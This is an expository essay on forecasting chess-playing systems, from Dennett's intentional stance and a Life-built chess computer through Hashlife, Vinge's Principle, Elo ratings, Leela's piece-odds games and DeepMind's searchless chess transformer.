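From the physical stance, the opponent applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state. They would have to trace the energy from their own move through every component until the reply comes out. Dennett called this "a pointless and herculean labor", though it would work in principle. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, where one fact, such as the computer being unplugged, is enough to predict that it will not reply.

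From the design stance, the opponent predicts the computer's move by working through the program's instructions. The prediction will be right as long as the machine runs as its designers intended, whatever it is made of. The amount of work depends on the level of detail, since the opponent can treat the machine as transistors, as multipliers and dividers, or as a few large parts that propose and test moves. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can say when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium requires physics.

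From the intentional stance, the opponent predicts the computer's move by asking which move would be best, given the goal of checkmate, the rules of chess and what the computer has stored about the position. This takes far less work than the other methods but is much riskier, because it assumes that the program is good as well as that the machine is working. The forecast may fail because the program has a weakness, because no single move is clearly best, or because the opponent plays worse than the computer and can't find the best move. The forecast may also depend on what the computer has stored about the opponent, such as a habit of handling knights badly.

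In 1971 Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. Using the physical stance and reading the full program are both forms of simulation, but the physical stance is much more detailed. Taking the intentional stance means attributing goals to the program.

### The chess game in the cells

Because Life is universal, any chess program can run on some arrangement of its cells. Streams of gliders could serve as a Turing machine's memory tape, and large assemblies of eaters and other objects could read it. Dennett took his estimate of such a machine's size from the writer William Poundstone, who thought that a self-reproducing pattern containing a universal computer would need on the order of 10^13 cells. On a screen with cells a millimetre wide, the pattern would be three kilometres across. Anyone far enough away to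 see all of it would see only a faint glow.

This is a plausible size. Programmers have since built a Life pattern that runs Tetris. It fits in a box of 2,940,928 by 10,295,296 cells, or about 30 trillion, of which about 29 billion are on.

Dennett has the machine play chess against itself. Nothing about the machine is hidden or uncertain, and he says that Life perfectly realises Laplace's picture of a predictable world. But finding the next move from Life's rule means following "a few trillion pixels through a few hundred thousand generations". Three trillion cells over 300,000 generations is about 10^18 cell updates, which would take about 30 years at a billion updates a second.

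Dennett's number of ticks is probably much too low. A square of three trillion cells is about 1.7 million cells wide, and a glider moves one cell every four ticks. In 300,000 ticks it would get less than a twentieth of the way across, and a chess calculation would presumably need many signals to travel between distant parts. But a sensible program would skip the empty regions, and in the Tetris pattern only about one cell in a thousand is on. The first correction increases the computation needed and the second reduces it, but the simulation would take an enormous amount either way.

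A chess position typically has about thirty legal moves, of which Dennett estimates that perhaps six are worth considering. In 1991 he wrote that the intentional stance can usually eliminate only 90% of the legal moves, which would leave about three. Either way, the forecaster gets a shortlist with much less work than simulating the machine. The forecast doesn't include the states of the machine's internal cells or the tick at which the move will appear, which depends on how long the program calculates.

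Dennett mentions a middle course as a step on the way to the intentional stance. Someone could treat the cells as a Turing machine and follow its symbols, ignoring the gliders. Anyone who could read the program off the cells could also copy it onto an ordinary computer. If the program considered thirty moves and thirty replies to each, a laptop could evaluate the 900 resulting positions almost instantly. Running the copy would let someone predict the exact move, including any blunder, without assuming that the program was trying to win.

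A person can therefore predict the computer's moves without simulating every cell, either by attributing a goal to it or by running a copy of its chess program. Running the copy avoids nearly all the work of simulating Life but none of the work of choosing a move. If the program examined many millions of positions, a person with only pencil and paper would still have to predict its moves from its goal.

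### What the chess forecast needs

To rank chess moves from a pattern of trillions of cells, a forecaster first needs a key that shows which cells record the board position and which glider streams represent particular moves. The forecaster also uses the key to translate a predicted move back into a prediction about Life. If the best move is for a rook to take the queen, the forecaster can predict that the machine will send out the glider stream for that move.

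Dennett compares the search for the key to codebreaking, which takes luck or cleverness. This search is part of the work of forecasting, although the forecaster has to do it only once for each machine.

A dishonest forecaster could choose the key afterwards, so that any output counted as a brilliant move. Dennett discusses a similar trick with a lectern. Someone could say the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, then correctly predict that it will not move. But they already knew it would not move, and invented the belief and desire to fit.

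A key that translates glider streams into chess moves is easier to test. A starting square and a finishing square can be combined in 64 × 64 = 4,096 ways, and about thirty of these are legal moves in a typical position. A wrong key that produced moves more or less at random would give a legal one less than 1% of the time, and ten in a row about once in 2 × 10^21 attempts. A forecaster who fixes the key in advance and then sees ten legal moves in a row can be practically certain that it is right.

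The test shows that the machine follows the rules of chess, but a program that picked legal moves at random would also pass. As with the square-root program, the forecaster needs some other reason to trust the goal description. Dennett accepts that the machine may be far from perfectly rational.

The philosopher Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, thinks that Dennett's idea would give a better account of ordinary talk about the mind without its "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality". Someone who has watched a chess program regularly bring its queen out too early will predict its openings better than someone who looks only for the best move. Dennett's method allows for this, because the forecaster starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption when the evidence requires it. But each revision adds a fact about the particular program,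 so the forecast relies less on the program's goal and more on its habits.

The remaining danger is debris. A stray glider from an earlier collision could hit the machine and break it in the middle of a game, and knowing chess would not help predict this. Checking for outside debris takes fairly little computation. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and its immediate neighbours, so no influence can travel faster than one cell per tick. If a border 300,000 cells wide around the machine is empty, nothing from outside can reach it for 300,000 ticks. Checking the border means looking once at about 2.4 trillion cells, while the simulation takes 10^18 updates. The check does not rule out debris that the machine makes itself.

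### Hashlife

*Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (Gosper, 1984) describes an algorithm, now called Hashlife, that also saves work but needs neither a key nor a goal. It stores intermediate results and reuses them when the same arrangement of cells reappears. Unlike coarse-graining, it loses no information.

It relies on the same limit of one cell per tick. A 4 × 4 block of cells determines its central 2 × 2 block one tick later. An 8 × 8 block determines its central 4 × 4 block two ticks later, and a 16 × 16 block determines its central 8 × 8 block four ticks later. Doubling the width of the block doubles the number of ticks that can be jumped.

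There are only 65,536 possible 4 × 4 blocks, so the computer has to work out the future of each at most once. It finds the future of an 8 × 8 block as follows.

1. It takes the nine overlapping 4 × 4 blocks inside the 8 × 8 block and looks up the centre of each after one tick.
2. It puts these nine 2 × 2 centres together to form a 6 × 6 square.
3. It takes the four overlapping 4 × 4 blocks inside that square and looks up their centres after one more tick.

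The last four centres make up the central 4 × 4 block after two ticks. The computer stores this answer, so it never has to work out the same 8 × 8 block again. The same thirteen-part method then gives the future of a 16 × 16 block from 8 × 8 blocks, and then of larger blocks in the same way.

For the three cells that switch between a row and a column, step-by-step simulation takes a trillion steps to reach tick one trillion. Hashlife gets there in about forty doublings because the same few blocks keep recurring. A closed form like the coin's would be quicker, but Hashlife works without advance knowledge that the pattern repeats. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's describes using Hashlife to run more complicated patterns for trillions of generations.

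Hashlife's savings depend on repetition. A disorderly pattern keeps producing new blocks, so Hashlife spends time and memory storing results it never reuses. A chess computer in Life would suit the algorithm better because it would contain many copies of the same few parts and a lot of empty space. According to Dr. Dobb's, people have used Hashlife to study large patterns that simulate Turing machines.

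No method can speed up a universal machine by more than a small factor on all inputs, including methods that translate the machine into Life and then run Hashlife. Hashlife may remove much of the extra work that comes from building a computer out of cells, such as waiting for gliders to arrive, but in general it cannot remove the work of choosing a good chess move.

### Fewer bits and fewer steps

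Dennett used the chess computer to argue that beliefs and goals are real in the way that a pattern in data is real. He was replying to philosophers who thought that beliefs must either be definite structures in the brain or not exist at all. A bit map describes data by listing every dot in turn. By Dennett's test, the data contain a real pattern if there is a more efficient description, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

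His illustrations each show 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, except where a computer has changed dots at random. A bit map of the picture takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the stripes and listing the exceptions takes far fewer, because ten bits are enough to number any of the 900 dots and the list therefore takes 90 bits.

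If 90 dots are wrong, the same list takes 900 bits, which is no shorter than the bit map. A more efficient code could still describe the exceptions in about 420 bits, so by Dennett's test the stripes are still there. If every dot is as likely to be wrong as right, no code does better than the bit map on average, and the stripes are gone. Dennett's test follows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if no program much shorter than the series can generate it.

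People can often use a pattern without knowing all its exceptions. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but his predictions take much more calculation. If Jones is wrong 10% of the time and both bet one coin at even odds, Jones gains an average of 0.8 coins per bet and Brown gains 0.9. If Jones can make two bets in the time Brown takes to make one, he gains 1.6 coins to Brown's 0.9. Both patterns are real, and the better one to use depends on the losses from errors and the time spent calculating.

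Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, treats whether a shorter description exists as an objective, mathematical fact. Which description to use, however, depends on how much detail the user can tolerate losing, how accurate the predictions must be and how much computing the user can do. He suggests adding the length of a rule to the length of the corrections it needs. For the string 0110111001101110, the rule "01101111 twice" takes eight bits and gets two digits wrong, which he counts as ten bits, compared with sixteen for the string itself.

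None of these counts includes the time it takes to use a description, which is the main saving in the chess case. A description can save a great many bits without saving any time. Written out in full, the history of three trillion cells over 300,000 ticks would take about 10^18 bits. Conway's rule and the starting pattern take only about three trillion bits, and they determine every later cell. The history is therefore extremely compressible, but recovering it from the short description means running the simulation. As far as anyone knows, the same is true of Rule 30's centre column. A table of stored answers, by contrast, takes up an enormous number of bits but requires almost no work to use.

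Predicting the chess machine's moves from its goal saves a lot of work, but the goal is not an especially short description of those moves. Specifying one of thirty legal moves takes about 4.9 bits. If the goal reliably narrows the choice to three, each move still takes about 1.6 bits. The program needs no further bits once the opponent's moves are known, so if it is 100,000 bits long, it becomes the shorter description after about 63,000 moves. Someone might therefore use the program to store a long record of the machine's games in as few bits as possible, but would use the goal to guess its next move quickly.

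### Nozick's Martians

If attributing a goal to a system is useful because it saves work, a predictor who doesn't need to save work may have no reason to do it. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection with Dennett. According to Dennett, Nozick imagined Martians to whom human beings were as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They could predict Wall Street prices by following every particle, without treating anyone as having beliefs or desires. If people count as believers only because others need the intentional stance to predict them, they would apparently not be believers from the Martians' point of view. Likewise, a Martian who could do 10^18 cell updates in an instant would not need to know that the Life pattern was playing chess.

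Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. They could predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors. But many other movements, by many other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and Martians who did not see this would have missed a real pattern.

Dennett added a story about a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She says that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks him to buy a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. Dennett says the human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

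An audience member in Oxford pointed out that the Martian could also have calculated the human's behaviour and so known his prediction in advance. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that such a poorly informed machine could produce a true sentence about the car.

The Martian's surprise is weak evidence for the reality of goals. Some philosophers point out that a Martian who could only calculate forwards, one moment at a time, would be just as surprised by predictions about inanimate things, such as where a pinball will end up. A Martian who understood that some outcomes are easier to predict than the paths to them would not be surprised in either case.

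This way of reasoning can produce something very like a belief. Suppose a researcher with no concept of minds has records of the friend who drives people to the airport. The car nearly always reaches the airport the passenger's flight leaves from, and it never exceeds a certain speed, so the researcher can work out roughly where it must be ten minutes before it arrives. Now suppose the airline moves the flight to another airport while the friend is driving with the radio and phone off. No signal about the change can reach the car, so it should move exactly as if the flight had not moved, and the researcher predicts that it will go to the wrong airport.

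Most people would say that the friend wants the passenger to catch the flight and falsely believes that it leaves from the first airport. The researcher reached the same prediction from past results, a speed limit and the signals that could reach the car. This suggests that descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals are more than a habit of human minds. But the records would not be enough to predict a particular chess move in a new position. They might show that the machine usually wins, but someone would still have to work out which move would help it win.

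Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a different reason why a goal might matter to a predictor with unlimited computing power. He thinks a goal explanation is legitimate only if it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common, and that not knowing the mechanism isn't enough to justify one. He calls this requirement the unity condition. An animal that waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical does not meet the condition, even if it usually gets food, because one stimulus and one response cover every case. An animal that gets food in many ways, in response to many different signals, meets the condition, and its goal supports predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow".

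By this test a thermostat has no goal, and presumably neither does the program that finds the square root of 2, since one short formula covers all its steps. The chess machine has a better claim to a goal. Its captures, retreats and sacrifices are varied glider streams, but they are all good moves in their positions. The program also covers them all, but only for this machine, while the goal description would apply equally to another machine with a completely different program.

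A Martian could also discover this by running both machines from many positions and noticing that they tended to give checkmate. The saving in work, counted in steps rather than seconds, does not depend on the Martian's speed. Ranking thirty moves takes anyone far fewer steps than computing 10^18 cell updates, and the Martian differs only in not minding the extra steps. Dennett similarly writes that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about how well it would work are objective.

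So Nozick's objection shows that a Martian who wanted only the state of every cell would gain nothing from knowing the computer's goal, but not that the goal is real only for limited predictors. The shortlist of moves is the answer to a different question, which the Martian could also answer by simulation.

Dennett defends a weaker realism about goals and beliefs than some realists would like. He accepts that two interpretations of the same system can predict its behavior about equally well but disagree in particular cases, with no further fact to settle which is correct. One observer might describe the Life machine as a strong chess program with an occasional fault, and another as a weaker program working perfectly. They could disagree about which of its moves were mistakes even if they agreed about the state of every cell.

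## Forecasting the result of a chess game without forecasting the moves

Dennett's forecaster used the chess computer's goal to narrow the computer's next move to a shortlist. The forecaster can also use that goal to predict the result of the game, often with much more certainty than the next move.

Yudkowsky's essay on the Read the Sequences website illustrates the difference by comparing Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, with "Mr. G", a grandmaster who has no chance of becoming world champion. An amateur can only guess either player's next move by looking for the best move they can find themselves, so they would guess the same move for both players in every position. Yudkowsky asks what the amateur's belief that Kasparov is the better player then consists of.

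His answer is that the belief is about how the game ends. Every possible final position is a win for Kasparov, a draw or a win for Mr. G, counting a resignation as a losing move. The stronger the amateur thinks Kasparov is, the more probability they put on a Kasparov win. They might give 78% to a win for Kasparov, 20% to a draw and 2% to a loss. Someone who thought the players were equal might say 25%, 50% and 25%. Each outcome covers an enormous number of final positions, so the forecast is vague about the board, but results can still refute it. If Kasparov won only 25 games out of 100, the amateur who said 78% would be wrong, even if they had guessed every move as well as they could.

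### Vinge's Principle

An amateur cannot reliably guess Kasparov's moves, and there is a simple argument that no weaker player could. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI safety, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match. If an amateur could predict every move Deep Blue would make, they could play those moves in their own games and do as well as Deep Blue. Amateurs don't play that well, so they can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves.

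The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Anyone who can predict all of Deep Blue's moves can play as well as Deep Blue. This doesn't hold for predicting only some moves, since an amateur can predict many of a grandmaster's moves, such as capturing a piece that has just taken one of theirs. A player as strong as Deep Blue might also be unable to predict its moves, because many positions have several good ones.

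Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how people predict a program that is much better than they are. As they become more confident in the program's ability, they become less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result. Deep Blue's programmers could no longer predict its moves once they had made it stronger than themselves, but they still knew that it would try to win.

A strong player's moves are hard to guess because the player sees things the forecaster doesn't. Beginners' moves are also hard to predict, because beginners can miss things in so many ways. An amateur can probably predict the moves of another amateur of similar strength better than those of a much stronger or weaker player.

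The article also argues that we can know something about minds better than our own, and that this knowledge isn't limited to predicting that they will achieve a known goal. Suppose explorers found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carried electrical power efficiently from one part to another without knowing what the power was for. The chess spectator, by contrast, is surer of the result than of the moves that lead to it.

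### RandomBlue

The article introduces a hypothetical player called RandomBlue to separate the two forecasts. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a forecaster assigns a probability to every legal move. These probabilities can be well calibrated, meaning that moves given a 5% chance are played 5% of the time, even if the forecaster knows nothing about chess strategy. For example, a forecaster who gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance is certain to be calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 will be played.

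RandomBlue chooses its moves by drawing at random from the forecaster's probabilities. If the forecaster thinks Deep Blue has a 30% chance of moving a certain knight, RandomBlue moves that knight 30% of the time. In any position, the forecaster therefore has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

Suppose that in every position the forecaster's probabilities put a total of 5% on losing blunders. The chance that RandomBlue plays 40 moves without making one is then 0.95^40, or about 13%. Over those 40 moves it makes two on average.

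The same calculation would give Deep Blue a 13% chance of playing a game without blunders, which the forecaster doesn't believe. The mistake is to treat the 5% as the chance that Deep Blue will blunder. The forecaster gave that 5% to particular moves, such as a pawn advance or a bishop's retreat, without realising that they lose. If asked directly whether Deep Blue was about to blunder, the forecaster would give a much lower figure.

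Consider a simplified game with ten turns, each offering one good move and one bad move. The forecaster can't tell which is which but is sure that Deep Blue can, so they give each move a 50% chance. Deep Blue then plays the good move on all ten turns, while RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, does so on average only once in 2^10 = 1,024 games. The forecaster could not have improved on 50% for any single move, but those probabilities don't show that Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is good.

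A logically omniscient forecaster, who knows every consequence of what they know, would have no such gap. In the simplified game they would know the good move and give it 100%, so RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue. The gap also disappears in real chess, even if the forecaster doesn't know which of several programs they are facing. The result of a game depends only on the moves, and the probability of a sequence of moves is the product of the probabilities of each move given the ones before it. The forecaster's probability that the program wins is the sum of these products over all the games it could win. RandomBlue draws its moves from the same probabilities, so it wins with exactly that probability.

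A real forecaster can't work out this sum. They are confident that Deep Blue will win because they know its goal and its ability, so the gap shows how much calculation is missing from their forecast of the moves. A forecaster who played better chess would leave a smaller gap. If they put only 1% of the probability on losing moves each turn, RandomBlue would get through 40 moves without a losing move in 67% of games.

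This measure works for chess because both players can see the whole board. A passenger without a map would have a gap between how well they can predict the turns and the arrival, even with unlimited powers of reasoning, because they lack information about the roads. The article's claim that only someone who isn't logically omniscient can have such a gap is therefore correct for chess but not for every case of this kind.

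The forecaster also reacts differently to an unexpected move depending on which player makes it. Suppose they assign a 1% chance to a move that gives up a rook. If RandomBlue plays it, it has probably just lost a rook, and the forecaster expects to win sooner. If Deep Blue plays it, its search must have rated the sacrifice above every other move, including the one the forecaster thought was best. The move is therefore probably much better than it looks, and the forecaster's position is probably worse than they thought. This inference relies on Deep Blue's search being good, so an unexpected move from a program with a known weakness is much less alarming.

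### Running the program by hand

A reader of Arbital's page on Vinge's Principle objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by doing its computations with pencil and paper, so Deep Blue is faster than we are but no more competent. The reader conceded that this would take "an unfeasible amount of time".

According to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a typical position has between 30 and 40 legal moves. With 35 moves in every position, there are 35^12 ways to continue for twelve turns, counting both players' turns, which is more than 3 × 10^18. Chess programs avoid examining most of these continuations by using alpha-beta search, which stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already available. At best, this reduces the number of positions to evaluate to about the square root, 35^6, or 1.8 billion. A person who evaluated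 one position a minute without sleeping would need about 3,500 years to choose one move.

This is simulation, and it saves none of the program's steps. It also doesn't contradict the argument about copying, because a person who worked through Deep Blue's program would play as well as Deep Blue if the opponent would wait thousands of years. But the objection shows that Vinge's Principle needs a limit on the forecaster's work. Arbital's version includes one, since it states that the programmers lose the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid".

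We can state Vinge's Principle more exactly by counting steps. Copying a predicted move takes almost no work, so predicting all of Deep Blue's moves must take at least about as many steps as the most efficient method of playing chess that well. This is a weaker claim than computational irreducibility, because Deep Blue's own method may not be the most efficient. According to Arbital's *Deep Blue*, modern programs play much better chess with much less computing power. The principle therefore allows, but doesn't guarantee, a predictor that takes far fewer steps than Deep Blue did, such as a network trained to copy a chess program's moves. A modern program alone wouldn't predict all of Deep Blue's moves, since it would choose a better move whenever Deep Blue made a mistake.

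Programmers who can't check a program's moves in advance need some other reason to trust it. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it searched through possible continuations and played the move it rated most likely to win, so they knew something about whatever move it would play without knowing which move that was. Fallenstein and Soares consider the same problem in *Vingean Reflection* for an artificial agent that improves itself, which would have to reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than it is. As Arbital describes the requirement, the agent must decide whether to approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

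### Putting a number on the result

Knowing that a program searches for winning moves doesn't tell us how well it will play. The team that built Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, knew exactly how it worked, and in 1990 they predicted that a deeper search would give it a rating of 3400, well above any human's. That year, Hans Berliner and colleagues, who had built a rival machine, concluded from experiments that deeper search alone would not reach world-championship level in the foreseeable future. Regan judges that Deep Blue ended up between the two projections.

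Those ratings are on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to forecast results. The forecast depends only on the difference between two players' ratings. If a player is D points ahead, their expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
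| 800 | 0.99 |

The formula treats a rating lead as odds. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, which gives an expected score of 10/11, or about 0.91, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The expected score doesn't determine how often games will be drawn. A player who wins 91 games out of 100 and loses 9 has the same score as one who wins 82 and draws 18.

Kasparov's highest rating was 2851, and the grandmaster title requires 2500. If Mr. G is rated 2500, the Elo formula gives Kasparov an expected score of 0.88, the same score implied by the amateur's forecast of 78% wins and 20% draws. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can make this forecast before the game starts.

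The forecast depends on the work already done in playing earlier games. After a series of games, the rating system subtracts the sum of a player's expected scores from their actual score, multiplies the difference by a constant, K, and adds the result to their rating. If K is 10, a player who draws a game with an expected score of 0.91 loses about 4 points. Each game provides very little information, so the United States Chess Federation treats a rating based on 25 or fewer games as provisional.

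This made it hard to rate chess computers. Regan estimates that in forty years they played only a few hundred games against strong humans under standard tournament conditions, and at most about a dozen for each major version of a program. So he also estimated ratings from the quality of the moves, as judged by a stronger program. For the 1996 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov, this gave the computer 2915 and Kasparov 2610. With a 305-point lead, Deep Blue should have scored about 5 points out of 6, but it scored 2. The margins of error were 200 points for Deep Blue and 235 for Kasparov, so the result doesn't discredit the method. But margins that wide show how little a forecaster could learn from six games, even by examining every move.

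A forecast from ratings assumes that both players are still trying to win, even though it doesn't mention goals. If Kasparov had secretly agreed to lose to Mr. G, his rating would still imply a score of 0.88, but somebody who knew of the agreement would expect zero, even though Kasparov's ability was the same. Past results measure how well a player pursues a particular goal, so they remain a good guide only while the goal stays the same.

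### Equal engines and solved positions

When two programs of similar strength have opposite goals, knowing those goals hardly helps to predict the winner. In the 2020 final of the Top Computer Engine Championship, a regular competition between chess programs, Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish by 52.5 points to 47.5, according to The Spectator's *Robot Wars*. That corresponds to a rating lead of about 17 points. Either program would have been a strong favourite against any human, but someone who knew this lead in advance could have predicted only that Leela would average 0.525 points per game against Stockfish, little better than a coin toss.

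The result therefore depends on the difference in ability, but this difference matters less as both players approach perfect play. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Regan uses this to argue that there is a limit to how far one player can outclass a strong program. Suppose a program could draw at least half its games against any opponent. Its expected score would never fall below 0.25, so no opponent could earn a rating more than about 190 points above it by playing it. If it could draw only one game in ten, the limit would be about 510 points. Either limit would also restrict how confidently anyone could forecast the opponent's victory, however capable the opponent became.

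In noughts and crosses, anyone who has learned the right replies will draw, so we can't expect a more intelligent player to win against them. As Arbital's article on Vingean uncertainty says, we may also be able to predict a superior player's moves in a very simple, closed domain where we already know the best play. Checkers is a much larger game, but a computer proof has shown that it is also a draw with perfect play.

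The Lomonosov tables contain perfect play for all chess positions with up to seven pieces and take up 140 terabytes in the form available online. In one of these positions, the winning side needs 545 moves to force checkmate. Anyone with the tables can look up whether a position is a win, loss or draw, and which moves preserve that result. A beginner could then predict the result of a game between two perfect players from such a position, and often their moves, without understanding why the moves work.

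Endgame tables predict the result of a game only if the players use them or play equally well. In 1978 Ken Thompson, who had worked out all positions in which a king and queen face a king and rook, challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against his program Belle. The position was a win for the queen, and Browne had 50 moves to take the rook. He failed the first time. After a lot of study he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. The table alone would have given the wrong forecast for the first game, and Browne's reputation alone probably would have too, because experts had badly underestimated how well the rook could defend.

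Finding the result of perfect play can take far more computation than predicting the result of a game between unequal players. For chess on an N × N board with no limit on the length of games, mathematicians have proved that deciding who should win is complete for exponential time, in the same sense that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. Some problems in this class provably have no polynomial-time solution, so this kind of chess has none either. The result concerns all board sizes together and proves nothing about the ordinary 8 × 8 board. Even on an enormous board, two players with a long record against each other would have ratings, and the Elo formula would take no more computation than it does for ordinary chess.

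### Playing without a queen

A capable player may also fail to reach its goal if it starts from a bad enough position. In chess we can test this by removing one of the stronger player's pieces, which is called giving odds. Since 2023 volunteers have run versions of Leela Chess Zero on the website Lichess that start without a knight, rook or queen against human opponents. Lichess and FIDE, the international chess federation, use different rating scales, so the two sets of numbers below can't be compared directly.

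In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the queen-odds version at about 1800 on Lichess in games where each side had at least five minutes plus five seconds a move. In April 2025 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, reported newer results in a forum thread, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. In games with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move, an opponent needed a Lichess rating of 2767 to score 50% when Leela had the white pieces, and 2607 when it had black. Shorter games favour Leela, but in 2024 they raised its rating at knight odds by only about 200 points, so most of the rise at queen odds seems to come from improvements to the program. The program's goal was the same throughout, and nobody could have derived these ratings from it.

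How long the humans have to think also makes a big difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games at rook odds in which the human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. That is a score of 71%, which corresponds to a lead of about 155 points by the Elo formula. Its opponents' average FIDE rating was 2166, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321. In games of a few minutes against some of the world's best players, also at rook odds, its performance rating was 2909. A forecaster who knew the handicap but not the time limit could therefore be wrong by almost 600 points.

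In the Jerusalem games, nobody beat Leela with a score below 97% on Lichess's measure of move accuracy, and some players who scored above 90% lost. Humans who start with an extra rook have a winning position, but they have to avoid serious mistakes for the whole game. Leela's chances depend on those mistakes, so a forecast of the result has to account for the opponent's weaknesses as well as Leela's ability.

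For the same reason, searching further did not always make Leela more likely to win. Leela chooses moves by exploring possible continuations, concentrating on the replies that look best for its opponent. When it starts without a queen, nearly every plan fails against the best replies. A longer search finds those replies, so Leela abandons traps that a human would probably have fallen into. According to *some data from leelapieceodds*, an online post and discussion, the program used to play worse once it had examined more than about a thousand continuations, because it refuted its own best ideas.

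The developers dealt with this by training the program against networks that imitate human players and by changing the search. In Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum thread from December 2025, one of the developers explains that after a certain point the new search stops updating its estimate of how the opponent will reply, so it keeps expecting human mistakes. *Search-contempt* (2025), which introduced the method, compared it with the ordinary search at queen odds. With 800 positions examined per move, the new search won 57.81% of its games and the ordinary search won 35.25%. Against humans online, the new search added about 150 rating points.

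Expecting the opponent to make mistakes also has disadvantages. One player complained that the queen-odds version sometimes made a terrible move right out of the opening. Kaufman thought this was probably because the search allowed for only very limited thought by the opponent. Unlike Deep Blue's opponents, who had reason to worry when it gave up a piece unexpectedly, this program's opponents might reasonably suspect a blunder.

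The program's strength also depends on its opponent, so it is difficult to describe with a single rating. In Jerusalem its performance rating was 2417 against titled players, almost 100 points higher than against the whole field. The Leela Chess Zero project explains that the settings assume an opponent good enough to score 50% at the handicap. If the opening goes well for the human, the program will therefore often accept an early draw by repeating moves. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

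Some individual results would have been hard to forecast from any of these averages. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, drew a match against Leela at queen odds with about a minute a side but lost 14–2 at knight odds in slightly longer games. In 2026 a $300 prize went to the first strong player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against masters and grandmasters. With an extra second a move for the humans, the grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan and Keith Arkell also failed, but Jeffery Xiong, who lost more games than he won on his first day, took the prize by 20 points to 14.

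With a large enough handicap, even a weak player can expect to win. One reader of *some data from leelapieceodds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, beat Leela on the tenth attempt when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader exchanged pieces whenever they could. Once Leela had only a king and a rook left, it had so few possible moves that the reader could check before each turn that none of them did any harm, without needing to predict which one Leela would choose.

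## A network that copies a chess engine without searching

The beginner who beat Leela after a huge head start did not need to know which moves it would play. Someone who wants to predict an engine's next move without running the engine could train a neural network on its past moves. If this works, it is possible to predict a capable optimizer without simulating it or attributing a goal to it.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried this with the chess engine Stockfish 16 in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took about 530 million different positions from 10 million Lichess games. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move, which gave 15.3 billion scored moves. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to reproduce the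 scores. It had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The network takes a description of the position and one legal move, and estimates the chance of winning. It does this for each legal move, about thirty in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest estimate, without trying out the opponent's replies.

### How well the copy matches

On positions from games played in another month, the network chose the same move as Stockfish 69.4% of the time. About 15% of those positions were also in the training data, mostly from openings. Knowing only that Stockfish plays to win is much less useful for predicting its move. Dennett's forecaster could usually narrow thirty legal moves to about three, and a guess among those would be right a third of the time.

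No predictor could reach 100% from the position alone, because Stockfish's scores depend partly on how far it searches in 50 milliseconds and on what remains in its memory from the last move it examined, but the network still has room to improve. A version with 9 million parameters agreed with Stockfish 64.2% of the time, so making the network thirty times larger added only about five percentage points. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would close the gap.

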